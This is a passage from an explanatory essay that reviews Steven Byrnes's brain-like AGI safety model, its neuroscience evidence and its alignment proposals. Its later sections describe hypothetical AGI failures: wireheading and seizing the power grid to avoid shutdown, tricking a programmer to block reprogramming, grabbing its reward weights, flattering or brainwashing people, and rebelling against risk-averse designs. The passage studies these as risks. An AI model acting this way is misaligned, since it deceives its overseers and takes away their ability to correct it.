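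As evidence, O'Reilly cites a 1991 theory by John Morton and Mark Johnson about how babies recognise faces. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns. Morton and Johnson proposed that a circuit beneath the cortex causes this, and that the cortex then learns from what the babies see. If so, the behaviour doesn't require a face template built into the cortex. An ability present at birth may therefore not depend on the cortex at all, which weakens many arguments that the cortex contains innate knowledge.

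The other main argument concerns how the brain is built. The neocortex has a fairly uniform structure, even though its parts come to do very different things. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put detailed instructions into the Steering Subsystem and little more than a general learning system into the cortex. However, counting cell types doesn't measure how much information is in the connections between cells, so a cortex with few cell types could still start with useful wiring.

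The best argument against Byrnes's view is that children can pick up a new word or work out a new toy from a few examples, even though many different rules would fit what they have seen. Tenenbaum and like-minded researchers conclude that learners need structured assumptions about the world to narrow these down. Byrnes can reply that the learning algorithm and the layout of the cortex, which he agrees are innate, already favour some patterns over others, and that a child trying out a new toy has already been learning for months or years. But the two sides have less to disagree about if the innate layout explains much of this fast learning.

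People who talk about "evolutionary pretraining" take a position in between. They think of the cortex as a neural network that evolution has already trained, so it can do useful things at birth and then keep learning. Engineers often start from a trained network to save time, and a young animal would benefit in the same way.

In the comments on *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor*, a reader suggested that evolution might preset some of a predictor's connections, so that an animal could flinch at the right moments from birth and improve with practice. Byrnes recalled a possible example in fruit flies, where certain output neurons receive signals that seem to bypass the usual random mixing of inputs. He thought that essentially everything important in his series would still hold if the model were changed in this way.

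That seems right for a few preset connections in a predictor. A cortex with many innate concepts would be a bigger problem. If some concepts had fixed locations, innate circuits could read them without Thought Assessors, and the scorecard would matter less. The cortex could still produce thoughts for other circuits to evaluate, so this division of labour depends less on the outcome of the dispute.

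### One neuroscientist's endorsement

Adam Marblestone, the neuroscientist who wrote the Asterisk essay, calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis" of the neuroscience literature and says that neuroscience supports the theory, but he also calls it "far from validated in its details". He thinks a proper test would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. His support isn't entirely independent, because he had already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

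Besides the count of cell types, Byrnes's evidence comes from birds and flies. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note is to the song it learned from its tutor. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. Both findings suggest that brains have several training signals and can generate some of them internally. Neither shows that a mammal's cortex produces thoughts and drops the ones that get a low valence.

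### Corrections to the anatomy

Byrnes has withdrawn some of his own claims about the brain. When he revised *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* in July 2024, he wrote that he had been "really confused about lots of things in 2022". He deleted much of the post's discussion of anatomy because it was incorrect. He also deleted most of a passage on different kinds of dopamine signals, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected his reading of one study. In the same round of revisions, he removed the passage on loops between cortex and basal ganglia from the post on the Thought Generator.

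The remaining evidence is suggestive. In a 2023 study, two small groups of amygdala cells, which are distinct from an early stage of development, became active in different circumstances and connected to different targets. Byrnes would expect this if the Thought Assessors for bodily reactions have innate connections, but his model requires dozens or hundreds of such groups. In another study, unpleasant events activated dopamine neurons that project to five regions, and he places Thought Assessors for bodily reactions in four of them. He says he has no "super-solid evidence either way".

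### Would the circuit work?

In a footnote to the 2024 text, Byrnes also says that he had only run through the predictor circuit in his head, not simulated it. He was optimistic that it would behave roughly as he described, perhaps after minor changes. In his 2026 revisions, he kept this footnote, explained the circuit more clearly, and added a way to switch off learning for a moment, but he did not include a simulation. He also removed a remark that his account of the man on the ladder felt like "speculation piled on top of speculation", without adding any evidence for that account.

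A commenter argued that the circuit might be unstable. In defer-to-predictor mode, a Thought Assessor learns to match its own output 0.3 seconds later. A constant output satisfies this condition, but so does any pattern that repeats every 0.3 seconds. For example, a signal that rises and falls once every 0.3 seconds always matches itself 0.3 seconds later, so there is no error to correct the oscillation.

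Whether such swings die out depends on the loop's gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks on each trip around the loop. For example, with a gain of 0.9, a disturbance would shrink to about 35% of its original size after ten trips, or three seconds. With a gain of 1.1, it would grow to 2.6 times its original size in the same time. The reader argued that accurate prediction requires a gain close to 1, which leaves little margin for error, and speculated that epileptic seizures might occur when the gain exceeds 1.

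Byrnes agreed that the repeating pattern would produce no error, but did not think it would arise. In his model, a Thought Assessor's output depends on its input and the strengths of its connections. If the input stays the same and the connections change slowly, the output cannot swing quickly. The reader objected that real neurons can fire rhythmically even when their input is constant. Byrnes answered that his model describes average firing rates, not individual spikes, and that people don't feel goosebumps come and go several times a second.

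The Thought Assessor might also learn far too slowly. If the Steering Subsystem overrode a signal for only one second a week, the Thought Assessor would receive a correction during about one second in 600,000. Byrnes replied that overrides often last longer than an instant. The man on the ladder, for instance, probably stayed up there for at least five or ten seconds after his fear disappeared. The hippocampus can also replay an important event many times, which gives the Thought Assessor more chances to learn from it.

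Byrnes added that slow learning need not mean slow reactions. Someone who learned a thousand times more slowly but practiced a thousand times as much would end up flinching from a golf ball just as quickly. The reader doubted that this helps, since nobody flinches often enough in one lifetime to make up for very slow learning. They also asked for an example of a general learning system that could learn most patterns and still keep the loop stable. Byrnes suggested taking any capable system and lowering its learning rate, but the reader objected that it would then learn too little before the person died.

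The 2026 text states more clearly that a Thought Assessor learns to keep its output steady while the Steering Subsystem defers to it. This does not settle the argument, because a pattern that repeats every 0.3 seconds would still go uncorrected. A simulation could show whether any learning rate is both fast enough for a human lifetime and slow enough to prevent the swings.

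## What does the model imply for making a brain-like AGI safe?

If Byrnes's model is right, a Thought Generator has no motives of its own. It can learn about the world and imagine what might happen next, but something else has to make one thought better than another. The innate drives of the Steering Subsystem do this in people, and programmers would have to write a reward function to do it in a brain-like AGI. In his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point", and says nobody yet knows which code would lead to good motives.

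### Do all motives rest on innate drives?

Byrnes thinks that when someone on hunger strike for freedom also wants to eat, both wishes come from innate drives that happen to conflict, as hunger and sleepiness can. The striker might instead say that the wish to eat is a mere urge, while the wish for freedom comes from reason. Some people, including Jeff Hawkins, map this contrast onto the brain, with deep desires in the Learning Subsystem and urges in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, the same question arises about that, and the chain of reasons has to end with something that just feels good or bad.

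A hunger striker may plan ahead to stop themselves from eating, but hardly anyone plans ahead to make themselves give in. Byrnes argues that this is because thinking strategically about oneself brings to mind how one looks to other people, which triggers social instincts such as pride. People's plans therefore favor those instincts over hunger.

Byrnes offers three further arguments. First, MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns games by trial and error and planning, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. Second, researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociality. Third, he accepts Hume's law, which holds that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. Without the Steering Subsystem, the cortex could only learn to predict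 its sensory input, so it would gain facts but no desires.

The rodent cells are the most direct evidence, but they show only that innate circuits can drive friendly behaviour and don't rule out other causes. MuZero was designed to have no other source of motivation. Hume's law concerns logic, whereas the question here is what a trained network will do. Language models initially learn only to predict text, yet they can give moral advice afterwards. Byrnes answers that nothing in biology learns the way they do, so his case depends on people being unable to absorb values just by observing others.

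One reader suggested that kindness might spread through culture without any reward, drawing on a theory called "cognitive gadgets". Infants learn at around 8 to 12 months that hidden objects still exist, and the reader proposed that they absorb this, also without reward, from a culture in which adults treat objects as permanent. Byrnes replied that baby chicks behave as if they understand object permanence even if they have never met another animal. He added that no culture exists in which people are kind because it has never occurred to them to be mean. People choose to be kind, he argued, so something must make kindness appealing. In his view, people imitate others because they want to. For example, they may have seen someone get an apple from a cabinet and want one too, or they may admire the cool kids at school who skateboard.

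It is unclear whether early imitation might shape the innate drives themselves. In Byrnes's account, an innate drive makes the approval of a teenager's idols rewarding, while culture can determine whether the teenager takes up skateboarding or the violin. This flexibility makes the account hard to test, because one can trace almost any value back to a wish for approval after the fact. A test would have to identify the circuit responsible and show what people value without it.

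### One machine, not two agents

In Byrnes's model, neither the Learning Subsystem nor the Steering Subsystem is an agent. The Learning Subsystem can't keep a thought going unless the Steering Subsystem endorses it, and the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world or have goals for the future. Byrnes therefore rejects the idea of a clever cortex trying to outwit a primitive brainstem.

Byrnes gives the example of the thought "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem". The innate circuits receive only the thought's scorecard and may well respond with positive valence, so the person goes ahead. These circuits don't process the plan's meaning and have no drive to preserve themselves, so the cortex hasn't deceived them. Byrnes compares the subsystems to two interconnected gears in a single machine. The designers of an AGI therefore can't rely on its Steering Subsystem to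 block a plan to rewrite that subsystem.

### Goals made of learned concepts

An AGI's goals would consist of valence attached to concepts in its world-model, just as a person can like football only because they have a concept of football. A person might enjoy something they have never come across, but they can't want it or plan for it. The reward function that programmers write doesn't contain the AGI's goals. The AGI would learn the relevant concepts itself, and programmers would have to find them in an enormous, unlabeled world-model.

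In this model, an AGI could know that a plan would bring a large reward and still not want to carry it out, because it would not judge plans by the reward it expects from them. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He knows it would cause very intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it, because credit assignment responds strongly to first-hand experience but not to reading about it.

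*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* therefore distinguishes two problems. Outer alignment means the reward function rewards what the designers intended. It failed for one Tetris-playing AI, which learned to survive forever by pausing the game. Inner alignment means the AGI's valence guesses match the reward function. Byrnes expects severe problems with both.

### Credit for the wrong concept

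Credit assignment attaches valence to whatever thought is active at the time, which may be the wrong one. After someone unexpectedly wins a prize, their brain may credit their hard work or their lucky underwear. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, the victim will be nervous around Jessa.

Brains have some protection against errors in credit assignment. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to link a taste to a shock or a sound to nausea. Byrnes suggests that the Thought Assessor for nausea receives signals about taste but not about sound, so it can't learn to respond to a sound. Timing matters too. If someone punches Byrnes in the back while he is thinking about a TV show, his attention has to move to the pain before credit assignment happens.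 Otherwise, the show would make him expect back pain.

These protections may not help with abstract concepts such as honesty. If trainers punish only the lies they notice, a dislike of lying and a dislike of getting caught will both fit the AGI's training. Whichever concept first predicts the rewards well tends to keep the credit, because accurate predictions leave no error to correct. Early in training, the AGI may not yet have a concept of honesty to receive the credit.

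The Thought Generator's concepts may not match human ones, and they will change as it learns. Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to do what its owner wants. At first it assumes that the owner has one consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people's wishes conflict and depend on context, so it is no longer clear what its goal refers to. Even seven years after deployment, an AGI that had been reliably helpful might read a philosophy book, become convinced that everything has a mind, and stop valuing human lives above rocks.

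### Wireheading and resistance to change

In a classic experiment, rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire for 24 hours, without stopping to eat, until they collapsed. An AGI might do the equivalent by overwriting the reward in its own memory. Byrnes thinks this is possible but not inevitable. To want reward, the AGI needs a concept of reward, and credit assignment has to give that concept positive valence. Almost all people want to feel good, but they also care about other things.

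A wireheading AGI could be dangerous, even if it sounds as harmless as a person in a drug-induced stupor. It could foresee that its operators would shut it down and repair it, so it would have a reason to take control of the power grid, or the whole world, before it started wireheading. Making the Thought Assessors more accurate would not solve the problem. If they predicted the reward from every plan perfectly, they would give a very high score to tampering with the reward signal, and if their predictions were imperfect, the AGI would be misaligned by definition. Byrnes concludes that designers must prevent some updates that would make the predictions more accurate.

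An AGI might also resist changes to its goals. Suppose an AGI wants to cure cancer and sees a programmer open her laptop to reprogram it. The thought of letting her gets negative valence because being reprogrammed would make a cure less likely. The thought of tricking her gets positive valence and stays. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which many different goals make the same steps useful, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining money. Byrnes thinks it comes from preferences about the future, especially weeks or months ahead. It isn't inevitable, because an AGI could combine these preferences with others, as people do. But he thinks an AGI with no preferences about the future would accomplish little and lose out to competitors.

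Developers today fix a badly behaved agent by turning it off, changing the reward function and trying again, but this stops working once the agent can anticipate being changed. Byrnes's model suggests a faster way to intervene. The Steering Subsystem combines scores using a formula that programmers wrote, so they could instantly change an AGI's deepest desires by changing the formula's weights, much as nausea makes cake unappealing. One reader objected that the AGI would try to prevent most such changes to protect its existing goals. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with preferences about the future would want to seize control of the weights, and said he had no good plan for using this kind of intervention.

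### Thought Assessors chosen for safety

Programmers could replace the Thought Assessors that predict goosebumps and salivation with others that matter for safety. One could assess whether a plan involves being helpful, another whether it involves deceiving anyone. Byrnes would not just add up the scores, because an excellent score on one could then make up for disastrous scores on the rest. He also suggests adding 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary. These would not affect the AGI's decisions, but would give programmers a rough idea of what it was thinking about.

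It is unclear how to train the safety predictors. Programmers could show the AGI labeled videos, but a video of Alice deceiving Bob shows other people's deception, not the AGI's own. This difference matters because Byrnes would be glad if an AGI disliked being deceptive, but if it disliked *people* being deceptive, he would want it shut down before it escaped and killed everyone. Programmers could instead let the AGI act and label what it does, but this may be dangerous, and the labels wouldn't distinguish being dishonest from getting caught.

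The AGI will also encounter situations unlike any in its training. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a monitor could detect them, for example by checking whether the Thought Assessors disagree in new ways. The monitor could then set the valence to negative, so that the AGI does nothing when in doubt. But if the AGI were always in doubt, programmers would probably make it less cautious until it did something useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

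### Making an AGI love human flourishing

Byrnes's 2023 post *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* describes a simpler approach, in which programmers find the pattern of activity for "human flourishing" in an AGI and give it a very high valence. They might find it by recording which parts of the AGI are active when people in videos say the words. In Byrnes's simple model, the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts, so raising a concept's valence makes plans involving it more appealing. He gives the example of someone who hears from the person they most admire that the moon is the best thing there is. They might then gaze at it more often, collect moon trading cards and oppose a villain who wanted to blow it up.

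Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this would lead to a good future. The pattern might represent a person saying "human flourishing" rather than flourishing itself. Programmers would have to make the change after the AGI understood the concept but before it could resist. The concept is also a loose set of associations, which might conflict when the AGI had to decide, for example, whether technologically enhanced people count as human.

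A commenter argued that people often value the wrong thing without noticing. Someone who thinks the moon is a white circle might protect a paper circle on the ceiling. People who say they value peace and harmony may just avoid conflicts, which makes them harder to resolve, and they use the same shallow values to judge any criticism. Byrnes agreed that an AGI could fail in similar ways. But the commenter expected a powerful AI's desires to become coherent before it did most of the important things, because conflicting desires tend to cancel out. Byrnes was more worried about what it would want in the meantime, since it might release plagues and regret it only when it was too late.

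### Reading the world-model

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network represent. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives four reasons not to rely on it. Some of what an AGI learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Even if people could understand any single entry in the world-model, there would be millions of them. The AGI would keep learning, so their analysis would go out of date. If they kept pausing it to update the analysis, a less careful company would overtake them.

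One critic suggested using the world-model to simulate where a plan leads, and rejecting any plan that would kill 200 million people. In reply, Byrnes described a world-model with 10 million unlabeled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. He asked how anyone could tell from the list whether the plan kills people. A human-speed AGI would also consult and edit this model about five times a second, far too fast for people to check each step. He still wants interpretability as part of a larger safety plan, because it could connect the designers' intentions directly to the AGI's goals.

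### Borrowing human social drives

Byrnes now focuses on human social drives. Marblestone, who endorsed his model in Asterisk, agrees that some of the insights most relevant to AI alignment will come from studying how the steering system trains the learner.

The two drives that matter most are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it rewarding for a person to think that a friend feels pleasure and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward uses the same mechanism when the friend is thinking about that person. It makes people want their friends and idols to like them, and can develop into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to pick fights.

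An AGI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward would push it to respect people's preferences and norms, but could also lead it to flatter people or brainwash them into admiring it. The AGI would also need to care about the right beings, and not about teddy bears. Byrnes thinks there should be some strength at which Sympathy Reward is useful without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what it is.

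Byrnes also considers whether honesty would survive great power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught, which a superintelligence might be able to rule out. But publicly disagreeing with someone hardly bothers him if he is confident that he is right, even when he knows they will think less of him. He concludes that his honesty comes mainly from pride in being honest and correct, which he traces to an innate dislike of confusion. This supports his favourite option, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options to people. His evidence is mostly introspection. He expects the plan to fail, but considers the alternatives he can think of even worse.

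The notes also discuss when an AGI's learned reactions should stop changing. Suppose it learns from labels for honest and dishonest behaviour. If it keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops learning from labels, its understanding of the world will still change, and its old reactions will lose their meaning. Values pose a similar dilemma. Unless designers lock some in, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes. But locking in even the belief that torture is bad would prevent moral growth and might make the AGI brittle.

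For a long time, Byrnes found every option unacceptable. He now leans towards letting the AGI's reactions and values keep changing, as they do in people, and trusting it to use foresight to preserve what matters to it. His 2023 plan relied on a single change to the AGI's desires, with almost no later corrections from a reward function. An AGI that only gave advice would postpone part of the problem, since it would not have to deploy new technology, but philosophical reasoning alone could still disrupt its concepts.

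A commenter on the notes preferred making AIs averse to risk, as William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose. Such an AI would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied with an example in which rebellion has a 50% chance of giving the AI everything it wants and a 50% chance of catastrophe. Honest advice has an X% chance of a good result and otherwise leads to the same catastrophe. Unless X is above 50, rebellion is better for the AI however much it dislikes risk, because rebellion is at least as likely to succeed and gives the AI more if it does. Byrnes doubts X would be that high. The commenter thought honest work would almost certainly reduce the danger, and hoped to persuade all companies to train their AIs this way.

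### Why not do what works for language models?

Chatbots mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way. If someone asks a coding model to make sure a file has no memory leaks, it usually won't delete all the code. Byrnes attributes this to how language models are trained. He thinks they get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating people, because training turns their observations directly into behaviour. A brain-like AGI would imitate people only when it wanted to, so it could understand its designers' intentions perfectly and still not adopt them. Byrnes borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humans and meant them to eat their own children. People would understand this but would not let the aliens correct the mistake.

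The reader who brought up object permanence challenged this contrast. If children absorb some values without reward, a brain-like AGI might pick up kindness from people in a similar way. The reader eventually accepted that human motives come from the Steering Subsystem, and that people therefore learn fundamentally differently from language models.

Byrnes also claims that, because language models learn by imitation, they can't really "figure things out" beyond the human distribution the way human societies can. Recent results in mathematics make this hard to maintain. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine described it as the first historically significant proof by an AI model and called its ideas innovative. In August, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic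 milestones*, reported that another internal OpenAI model had solved ten other significant open problems. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, wrote of these problems, "I feel their importance in my bones", and recalled spending a couple of years in graduate school on one of them. The solution to another shows that it is hard to find even approximate answers to the Closest Vector Problem, which asks for the point in a regular grid that is nearest to a given point.

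Byrnes could defend a narrower claim, since the proofs don't test some of his examples of what language models can't do, such as inventing language from scratch or building a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. But the proofs do challenge his argument about safety, in which he attributes both the good behaviour of language models and their limits to imitation. If imitation can produce original mathematics, it limits the models less than he thought, and developers may be able to go further with it before they need anything brain-like. If the originality comes from reinforcement learning instead, language models are becoming more like the agents he worries about, and their good behaviour may not last.
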